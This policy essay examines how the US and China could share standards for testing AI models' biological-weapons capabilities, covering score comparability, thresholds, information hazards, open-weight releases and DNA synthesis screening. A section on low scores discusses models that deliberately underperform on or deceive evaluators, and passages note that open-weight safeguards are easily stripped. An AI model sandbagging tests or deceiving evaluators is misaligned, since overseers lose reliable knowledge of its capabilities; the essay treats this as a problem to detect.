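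Most comparisons between rows of the table tell us little. GPQA scores are higher than those on the virology test because the questions are different, so Kimi K2 Thinking's 83.8% doesn't show that it would outscore o3 on virology. Nobody can convert a place in Shanghai's yellow zone into a percentage or into CB-1. The two virology test rows share the same questions, but different organisations ran them 19 months apart, possibly with different prompts and settings. Anthropic's 0.64 is a score for people's written plans, so it isn't comparable with a model's exam result.

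Even testers who work together can have trouble treating models equally. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British institutes switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to see their full ability. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, the Chinese model, because of how it was hosted. Its overall cyber score was less certain than the others because it came from a single set of 41 tasks. A biological comparison would face the same practical problems, and the testers would also have to keep many of the questions secret.

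Much of the official evidence is not public. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI has not published results for most of its evaluations. The CAC lists services that have completed their filing but does not publish test scores. Most of what outsiders know about models' biological capabilities therefore comes from companies and research institutes, which decide what to leave out.

### Common ground and differences

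The two countries differ less in their researchers' approaches than in their laws. Shanghai's yellow line and the American companies' lower thresholds both call for more protection before the worst case is certain. The governments' official reviews focus on other risks, hacking in the United States and content in China. Either government can stop a model, but neither has publicly said which biological test result would lead it to do so.

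| Point | United States | China | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | SB 53 in California; export controls. Federal testing is voluntary | The 2023 measures on generative AI. Framework 2.0 and the Shanghai framework are advisory | No known national rule requires a biological capability test |
| Threat model | Companies separate known weapons from new ones; the 2026 order covers only hacking | Framework 2.0 names terrorists and extremists; the compulsory assessment is mainly about content | Concern about non-state actors making weapons |
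| Threshold | High and Critical at OpenAI; CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic; a secret NSA threshold for hacking | Yellow and red lines in Shanghai; a 95% refusal rate in the 2024 technical document | A lower level that calls for safeguards and a higher one for the gravest risks |
| Independence of the tester | Companies test themselves; CAISI is separate but needs their cooperation and answers informally to the White House | Providers carry out the assessment under the CAC's oversight; Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models | Official testers are not independent of their governments |
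| Publication | Companies publish selected results; CAISI has largely stopped; the NSA's work is classified | Institutes publish research; the CAC lists services without scores | The public sees few official results |
| Power to stop a release | No licensing, but the government used export controls in June 2026 | The CAC can keep a service from the Chinese public | Real power, with no published link to a biological result |

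## How the two countries could share a testing standard

American and Chinese testers can't compare their results now. A shared standard would let them do so, and perhaps eventually rely on each other's results. The two countries could build the standard in steps, the first of which would give away almost nothing.

Several groups outside government have worked on parts of this. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents to find subjects the governments could usefully discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what rivals risk when they do safety research together. INHR, a US-registered organisation that co-hosts unofficial talks among experts from 13 countries, published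 *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) with endorsements from American and Chinese institutions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, issued a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) after a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025.

| Step | What the two sides exchange | What it could reveal | Who asks for it |
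|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common terms | Definitions of words such as "novice" and "uplift" | Almost nothing | Godek and Elmgren, for incidents; Bucknall and colleagues rate shared protocols as a lower-risk area |
| 2. Threat models and thresholds | Which attackers worry them, and how much help from a model is too much | What each side fears, and perhaps where it is weak | Siddiqui and colleagues; INHR, for national standards |
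| 3. Test methods | How testers write questions, prompt the model and grade its answers | Ways to get more out of a model | Bessent, as an expectation; INHR |
| 4. Equivalent tests at home | A common specification and summaries of results | How capable each side's own models are | The Chinese expert in AI Safety in China who suggested parallel exercises |
| 5. Joint tests or accepted results | Access to models, or enough evidence to trust a result without it | Models, test material and security arrangements | The same expert, for joint exercises |

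The NTI and CACDA statement calls for joint international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, including those from AI. NTI's summary of its seven points does not mention a common test for models, so the statement doesn't fit neatly into any row.

### Agreeing on what to measure

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that minimal safety measures for AI would be good. When a reporter asked what they would be, he said the two leaders had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Presidents can leave definitions to their officials, who would have to agree on them before testers in the two countries could compare anything.

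The hardest term to define in a shared standard may be "dangerous". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in a 2024 safety benchmark. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the benchmark listed them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, focused on how much a model adds to what people can already do with the internet. A model that repeats an alarming fact from a library book would do badly under the Chinese approach but not under the American one, because people could already find that fact.

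CAICT later moved the item under a heading about red lines, so the two approaches may have grown closer. The comparison is also old, since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's order for the American view. They found "quite strong overlap" in concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the Chinese documents mentioned it less often.

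Shared definitions of ordinary terms such as "novice" also matter. The 2025 laboratory trial counted people as novices if they had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. If a Chinese trial recruited second-year biology students and called them novices, its results would differ from the American ones even if the models were identical. A glossary with a few worked examples would prevent this with little effort. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of work one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, because both sides are only writing down what they already know. But they warn that governments and companies sometimes bend international standards to suit themselves.

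The second step is to agree on what kind of attacker the tests should assume and how much help an AI model can give before it is too dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which dangers every developer must test for and what the critical thresholds should be. They think unofficial dialogues have already shown that some initial agreement is possible. INHR would start with harms that could have a global impact and leave lesser biological risks for later.

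Terrorists and other non-state actors are the obvious attackers for a shared test to assume, since the two governments would stop talking if the threat model named either of them. In May, Bessent said the planned protocol was meant "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Preventing non-state actors from misusing biotechnology is also the first of the seven points from NTI and CACDA.

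Under a common threshold, a model might cross the lower line if novices complete a harmless laboratory project at least twice as often with it as with the internet alone. This example reveals nothing about weapons, but it would be expensive to apply. In the 2025 trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial. The two countries would need an easier project that more people finish, or written tests that they check against an occasional large trial.

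### Whether biology is the right place to start

The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) argued for starting with chemical and biological weapons. Neither government wants them to spread, and both have experience with controlling them. The United States had recently destroyed the last of its old chemical weapons, and China had accepted hundreds of international inspections under the chemical weapons ban. Cooperation might also ease some of the distrust left by the Covid-19 pandemic.

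Part of the technical argument is now out of date. A March 2024 article in The Diplomat argued that a chatbot was unlikely to give an untrained person the skills needed to make a biological weapon, and cited research that found little advantage over the internet. Models have since outperformed virologists on written troubleshooting questions, though the laboratory evidence that they help novices is still weak. The article described specialised software for designing proteins and other biological material as a greater concern, and this concern has become more pressing now that AI agents can operate some of these programs. A test of chatbot conversations alone would miss this risk. INHR recommends assessing models together with the tools and robots they can control.

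Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, because tests for dangerous abilities can require secret knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly want technical standards bodies to keep to commercial product safety and leave national security to governments. But the two countries' shared interest is clearest on biological weapons, where sharing is unusually hard, and a joint test for biased content would teach them very little about that risk. Testing models on ordinary laboratory biology seems the better compromise, since it involves many of the same skills as dangerous work and neither side has to mention pathogens.

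### Exchanging methods

Bessent's remark about exchanging best practices for testing belongs to the third step, but the phrase could mean several things. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also expected the two sides to share best practices, but his example was managing AI's effect on youth employment, according to TAG24. The Reuters report of Bessent's CNBC interview after Shenzhen, published by AsiaOne, does not mention testing. In that interview, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so American testers may have to share methods with people whose products their government describes as a threat.

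Testers in the two countries would need to share the details that affect a score, including how many questions the test had, how many attempts the model got at each, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on, and how graders treated refusals. They could also share a few retired questions to show the style and difficulty of the rest.

Elicitation techniques are harder to share because they might help a rival improve its products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. The two sides could partly avoid this problem by describing how much effort they made, such as the number of attempts and hours of work, without giving the exact prompts. That wouldn't make the results fully comparable, but it would show when one tester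 had tried much harder than the other.

Testing software, which puts questions to a model and records the answers, is easier to share because it need not contain any dangerous questions. The British AI Safety Institute built one such program, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that launched without China, used both in a pilot joint exercise. Chinese laboratories could remove one possible cause of different scores by running the same programs, even without joining the network.

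In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons. A rule for scoring answers can also be described without revealing weapons secrets, unlike an answer key to questions about weapons.

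### One model, two scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory download the same open-weight model and test its ability to troubleshoot harmless experiments. Each uses its own set of 100 questions. The model scores 62% in the American laboratory and 55% in the Chinese one. These numbers are invented.

The gap looks large enough to argue about, but some of it could be luck, because a different selection of questions would have produced different scores. The standard error of the difference estimates how much the gap typically varies for this reason:

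SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) = 0.07, or about 7 points. As a rough rule, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that is at least twice its standard error. The gap here is only about 7 points, so the two results do not reliably differ.

| Questions in each laboratory | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
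|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | −6.6 to 20.6 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 0.2 to 13.8 points |
| 1,600 | 1.7 points | 3.6 to 10.4 points |

If each laboratory used 400 questions, the difference between the same scores would be barely statistically significant. If the true gap were 7 points, tests of this size would detect it only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, each laboratory would need about 770 questions, more than twice the 322 in the whole Virology Capabilities Test.

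The laboratories could save a lot of work by using the same questions. Models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that of 100 shared questions, the model gets 52 right in both laboratories, 10 right only in the American one, 3 right only in the Chinese one, and 35 wrong in both. The scores are still 62% and 55%, but because the results differ on only 13 questions, the standard error of the difference between the scores falls to about 3.5 points. Without shared questions, each laboratory would need about 400 to get it that low. The drawback is that each side sees the other's questions.

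Adding more questions can show whether a gap between the two laboratories' scores is real, but not what caused it. One laboratory may have written harder questions, or the two may have treated the model differently. Suppose both test the same model on 100 shared questions. The Chinese testers ask each question once, in plain words, and the model gets 55 right. The American testers also tell it to check its reasoning and try again, which corrects 7 of the 45 wrong answers and raises its score to 62. The whole gap comes from elicitation, meaning how the testers prompt the model.

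Refusals could produce the same gap. Suppose the model would get 62% right with its safeguards off, but the Chinese laboratory leaves them on. The model refuses 11 of the 100 questions, which the graders mark wrong, and gets 62% of the other 89 right, for a total of about 55 correct answers. With 10,000 questions in each laboratory, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.7 points, so both sides would be almost certain that the scores differed, even though the model's knowledge was the same.

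They could find the cause by swapping methods.

| | American method | Chinese method |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 62% | 55% |
| Chinese laboratory | 62% | 55% |

In this pattern, the score depends on the method, wherever the test takes place. If the rows differed instead, the laboratories would look for a difference in procedure they had not written down, such as stricter graders. This would be a good first project for the AI Dialogue because it requires no secret model or dangerous questions. The testers could also choose a model from a third country, so that a disagreement about the result would embarrass neither the US nor China.

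A threshold also needs a margin of error. If the threshold in this example were 60%, the American laboratory would place the model above it and the Chinese laboratory would place it below, even though their results are compatible.

### Each side testing its own models

In the fourth step, each country would run an equivalent test at home on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination rather than collaboration, because the countries would pursue a common goal separately and in parallel instead of doing the work together. They mention a precedent in cryptography, where countries have developed international security standards together while each keeps its own secure systems.

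The two countries could make their tests comparable by running both on the same few open-weight models. Suppose three such models score 30%, 50% and 70% on the American test and 20%, 40% and 60% on the Chinese one. The Chinese test would then appear to be about 10 points harder, so a score of 55% on it would correspond to roughly 65% on the American test. Neither country would have to show the other the questions it is using.

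This conversion works only if both tests measure the same ability. It also becomes unreliable for scores above that of the strongest reference model. This could affect the most capable American models, which are closed and may score higher than any model the Chinese testers can download. The testers would have to repeat the exercise whenever better open-weight models came out.

Each government would then send the other a short summary. It might give the version of the test, the number of questions, how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and whether the model was below, near or above the agreed threshold. Even a short summary would tell a rival something about an unreleased model, and developers would object. Waiting until the model's release would avoid this but make the summary less useful as a warning. The governments could also start by confirming only that a developer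 had run the test.

INHR recommends that governments build their own capacity to test models for dangerous biological capabilities, and that each name an official technical contact for other governments. CAISI could be both the tester and the contact for the United States. In China, the research institutes have the testing skills and the CAC has the authority, so Beijing would probably have to name two bodies or tell one to work for the other.

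### Testing together

In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and several members of the international network of AI safety institutes took part in a pilot. These exercises are good precedents for the technical work, but the politics would be harder with China because the participants were allies who already share intelligence and don't suspect each other of stealing models.

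The Cold War offers closer parallels. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first. Similarly, both sides in a joint model test could approve the software in advance, and it would release only an agreed summary. However, a camera's resolution physically limits what it can record, while a tester with free access to a model can keep asking it new questions.

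Each side might also damage or spy on the other's models and testing systems. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint exercises may require privileged access to both, which a partner could use to compromise them. They also worry about hidden weaknesses in software that rivals build together. For verification tools, they suggest developing the code in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The same approach could work for testing software.

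Joint testing would also give Beijing far more new access than Washington, unless Chinese companies brought unreleased models. CAISI can already download and test most Chinese frontier models, but Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American ones. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American technological lead. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

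The two sides could instead accept each other's results. This exposes less, because neither side needs access to the other's models, but each government would need a lot of trust in the other's testers to accept results it hasn't reproduced. Partial acceptance would be a sensible start. For example, Chinese officials could prepare for misuse of a model that an American report places above the threshold, but treat a report that a model is below the threshold as unconfirmed. Developers have little reason to exaggerate their models' dangers to a foreign government, but they may well want to play them down.

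### What testers can safely share

The strongest argument against a common test is that the material needed to run it could cause harm, though the risk depends heavily on what that material is.

| Material | Sensible treatment | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, scoring rules and basic software | Share openly | Very little |
| Retired questions on harmless biology | Share between testers | A few hints about the live questions |
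| Live questions on harmless biology | Keep private or run on a sealed system | Leaks that raise scores |
| New elicitation techniques | Describe the effort, not the technique | Better models for the rival |
| Questions close to weapons work, with answers | Keep at home | Help for an attacker |

Each side could keep a private set of questions to check whether leaks of the shared questions have raised a model's score. If a model scored 80% on 100 shared questions but only 60% on 100 private ones of similar difficulty, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, and the testers should suspect a leak.

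Test questions are hard to keep private when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer can record them there, so each question may be secret only once. With a downloaded model, the questions never leave the tester's own computers. Bucknall and colleagues cite early proofs of concept for secure testing environments that keep the questions hidden, but these would need more development before two rival intelligence services would both trust them.

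Information hazards are more serious than leaks, because nobody can withdraw dangerous knowledge once it is out. A list of questions about weapons shows which problems its writers think an attacker must solve, and the answer key gives the solutions. Even a detailed breakdown of scores could show an attacker which stages a model is good at. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could use a numerical test of that ability to measure progress.

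Harmless substitute tasks avoid much of this. INHR recommends that governments work with companies to develop safe proxy experiments where testers need them, and that testers avoid any laboratory check that might create something dangerous. The 2025 trial worked this way. But a substitute may leave out whatever makes the real work difficult, so a model could help much more with the harmless version than with the dangerous one, or the other way round. Each government could have cleared experts check in secret how well the substitute reflects the real task, but the other government would have to trust their findings. The joint reports should therefore state only how much a model helps with laboratory work.

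Governments may also worry that a very well-informed question about weapons could suggest they had studied them closely, and that asking to see the other side's questions could look like spying. The two sides could avoid this by asking civilian specialists to write the substitutes from published science. INHR's endorsers include biosecurity centres at Johns Hopkins University and Tianjin University, and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At least the two university centres already support the same recommendations on testing, though this doesn't commit either government.

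### Low scores and results nobody can check

A model might deliberately do badly on a test, or a developer might train it to. Chinese experts have begun to take the first possibility seriously. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. That gives the two countries' testers a shared technical problem. One side could, for example, secretly train a harmless model to hide what it knows about plant biology, then see whether the other side's methods detect it.

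A dishonest developer is harder to deal with, because it could submit a weaker version of its model. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The developer would send the fingerprint with the test result. If it later released the model's weights, anyone could check them against the fingerprint and repeat the test. This should work fairly well for Chinese companies that publish their weights, since they would expect American testers to catch them if they had submitted a different model.

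The fingerprint of a closed model proves much less, since outsiders can't see which files are running on the company's servers. Somebody inside would have to confirm the match. Dario Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and they could do this. The Indian Express quotes the analyst Poe Zhao as saying that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. Even if both countries had such evaluators, neither government would have much reason to trust one chosen by the other.

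Bucknall and colleagues recommend research on verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. Some of these methods use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a company could prove that a particular model got 55 of 100 agreed questions right without handing over the model. But the proof would not show that the questions were good, that the testers had tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities, or that the model had performed as well as it could.

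### A host in a third country

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if a third party ran the test. INHR's biology working group first met in Thailand, the United States and online, and later alongside conferences in Geneva and Shanghai. Tests would be much harder to host than meetings. The host would receive private questions from each government, run the models on its own computers and publish a summary in a form both had approved. Singapore would be a plausible choice because it belongs to the international network and already has suitable software.

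This could work for open-weight models with existing technology. Neither government would see the other's questions, and both could send observers. The developer of a closed American model would have to either send its weights abroad, which neither the company nor Washington is likely to allow, or let the host question the model remotely, in which case the company could record the questions.

The host would also become a target for spies, because it would hold both countries' questions. Theft of questions about harmless biology would not be dangerous, and the two countries could write new ones, but questions close to weapons work are material that both want to keep from terrorists. A third-country test should therefore use only questions that both governments would accept being made public.

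## What should follow when a model fails the test

A model fails a test of biological weapons capability if it scores too high. A shared test is of little use unless a failure leads to action. The right response depends mainly on where the model runs. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

The table gives one sensible set of responses. It applies the two-level thresholds of the American companies and Shanghai AI Laboratory to both kinds of model. Neither government has agreed to anything like it.

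| Test result | Model on the developer's servers | Model whose weights the developer wants to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the lower threshold | Normal release | Normal release |
| Near the lower threshold | Filters and monitoring | Further tests on a version trained to be as dangerous as possible |
| Above the lower threshold | The same, with identity checks for people who need sensitive biology | Keep the weights private or publish a less capable version |
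| Above the upper threshold | A few approved users, or no release | No publication |

The rules for publishing weights are stricter because a mistake there is permanent.

### Models on a company's servers

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The developer can improve the filter at any time after the model's release.

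Filters inevitably block many harmless requests because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask a million biology questions in a day and ten are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Safeguards also blocked legitimate work when Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

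Identity checks reduce this problem. A company can confirm who a scientist is and where they work, then give them fuller access than the public gets. NTI recommends this approach, known as managed access, for specialised biological models that add to the risk of misuse. But a biologist with a university post can still have bad intentions, so the company also has to monitor what approved users do. Anthropic says it banned and reported the accounts behind the suspected weapons research it disclosed in September 2026, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could take these steps only because it oversees the system the model ran on.

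The strictest option short of withholding a model entirely is to approve each organisation that uses it. When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. According to Brookings, this programme, Project Glasswing, has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The programme gave defenders time, and banks made urgent repairs.

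Most of the evidence for these measures comes from the companies that run them, and none of it shows what share of dangerous requests a filter stops. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the American research organisation RAND, warns in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that people can tamper with closed models too. Still, a company that finds a failure can fix it for every user at once.

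### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is a set of files. Once other people have copied them, the developer can't delete the copies, see who is using them or ban anyone. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's built-in protections through ordinary customisation, while leaving its abilities intact.

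Guerra's team tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks and found their capabilities quite close to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", so a model's refusals may deter a curious teenager but won't stop a determined group.

Developers therefore have to take precautions before they publish. One option is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user can't extract knowledge the model never learned. But a user could supply the missing material later, and thorough filtering might also make the model worse at ordinary medicine. Developers also have to decide to filter before training, so a developer whose finished model fails the test would have to train another one.

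A developer can also keep its strongest version on its own servers and publish a weaker one, which needs its own test. Or it can release a model in stages, first as a hosted service and months later as downloadable files, and watch for signs of misuse in between. Staged release is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop after the first stage. Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra says it is unclear whether they will succeed.

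The most informative check is to imitate an attacker. OpenAI did this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025. It trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave it a web browser for the biological tasks. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

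That is better evidence for a safe release than any refusal rate, because it doesn't rely on the safeguards staying in place. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and o3 had already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions, so a result below o3's is only moderately reassuring. The test also used 2025 methods, and people will still have copies of gpt-oss when better training methods and tools exist. A developer should therefore publish a model only if it scores well below the threshold.

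### How much time a restriction buys

If one company withholds a dangerous model, another may soon publish the weights of an equally capable one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. If that range held for Mythos, which Anthropic withheld in April, open models caught up with it between early August and early November.

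Neither figure measures biology, where Guerra's results and DeepSeek V4 Pro's general science scores suggest the lag may be shorter. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that Chinese frontier models match leading Western ones on tests of biological knowledge with dangerous uses but have much less effective safeguards.

Four months is little time for a government to prepare. The new American rules on DNA orders, for example, will take 340 days to come fully into force. If officials had started work on them only when a closed model crossed a threshold, they would have finished about seven months after an open model caught up. Preparations that take many months should therefore begin when a model reaches the lower threshold.

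The lag also gives Beijing a practical reason to want American test results. If Washington reported that a closed American model had crossed the upper threshold, Chinese officials could roughly estimate when their own developers might be ready to publish a similar model, and insist on a test before then.

### The protocol on non-state actors

In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Bessent announced a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He did not say what those practices would be in the remarks quoted at length in *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). Officials were worried at the time that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Trump said the two sides discussed "guardrails" at the summit, and Logogram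 thinks these may have included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The first AI talks took place on 20 September, 18 weeks after his announcement, and the AI passages in that month's official texts do not mention a protocol. Neither government appears to have published a draft.

The difficult part would be deciding what counts as a terrorist getting hold of a model. If it means stealing private weights, the two governments could fairly easily agree that developers should improve their security. If it also means opening an account with a hosted service, they could agree on identity checks. But a terrorist can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, so a protocol covering those models would have to limit their publication. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing could hardly accept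 such limits without changing its industrial policy.

Bessent also told CNBC that the United States would "put in US best practices, US values on this" and then spread them to the world. That sounds more like an American standard than a joint protocol.

### Whether to limit open releases

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the two countries' experts to work together on making open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem. But they think pressing China to restrict such models would be a mistake. Chinese developers publish weights so that companies at home and abroad will build on them, and Beijing would see American pressure as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Washington would also be asking for restrictions it doesn't place on American open models, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value".

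The opposing argument is that a test protects nobody if the developer can publish the model whatever the result. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". If he is right, the decision to publish is the only real control. Joe Khawam, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain.

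The industry is also divided over open weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit them. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open ones.

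The companies' argument works better for hacking than for biology. A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can often fix it within days, but developing a new vaccine takes far longer. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations that run open models to supply the missing controls themselves. That is reasonable advice for a bank, but it doesn't help when the person running the model intends to misuse it.

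A failed test can help health agencies and DNA suppliers prepare even without limits on release, but the warning is much less useful if the model's weights are already public. A narrow release limit might satisfy both sides. Beijing could make the red line in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework binding without adopting an American standard, and Washington could likewise make an American company's upper threshold binding.

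Such a limit would have affected none of the models the laboratory tested in July 2025, while a limit at its yellow line could have affected most of them. The two governments would probably find it much harder to agree on what to do about models between the two lines.

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith suggests a different kind of cooperation, in which the United States would watch online forums for signs that people are building harmful biological models and would not rule out exchanging the resulting intelligence with China. This would not restrict ordinary open releases. But to exchange intelligence, American agencies would have to reveal something about how they watch those forums, which they may find harder to accept than a limit on publication.

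### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists order custom DNA and RNA from specialised companies or make it on a machine in their own laboratory. In DNA synthesis screening, the companies compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. The screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

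Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous attempts and screening stops 80% of the rest. Only 2% get past both. Without the safeguards, 20% get through, and without screening either, all of them do. This calculation is too optimistic, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the other, but it shows why screening becomes more important as open models improve.

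Private firms took the first steps against misuse after scientists made a virus from chemicals in 2002, and they had developed screening software by the middle of the decade, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes the Chinese companies BGI and GenScript, promise to screen both orders and customers. The non-profit IBBIS offers suppliers a basic screening tool. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning American policy with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which would make it easier for suppliers elsewhere to follow the same rules.

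ChinaTalk estimates that firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. But a small supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore count companies instead of capacity. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic trials.

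Under a national policy the United States issued on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New laboratory machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework the policy replaces let suppliers choose their own screening software. NIST will now test the software and set the standards. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

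The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University nevertheless calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Two bills in Congress could close the gap in coverage. The Senate's version would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening.

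China has about 34% of the world's suppliers but no national requirement to screen orders. ChinaTalk thinks parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one, and that China could check customers more easily because it already verifies the identity of most of its population. Identity checks would help, but a supplier also needs to know whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order.

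Screening software needs constant maintenance. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that, in computer tests, the software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had distributed fixes before it appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The two governments should take the modest but useful step of ensuring that American and Chinese suppliers can receive such fixes at the same time.

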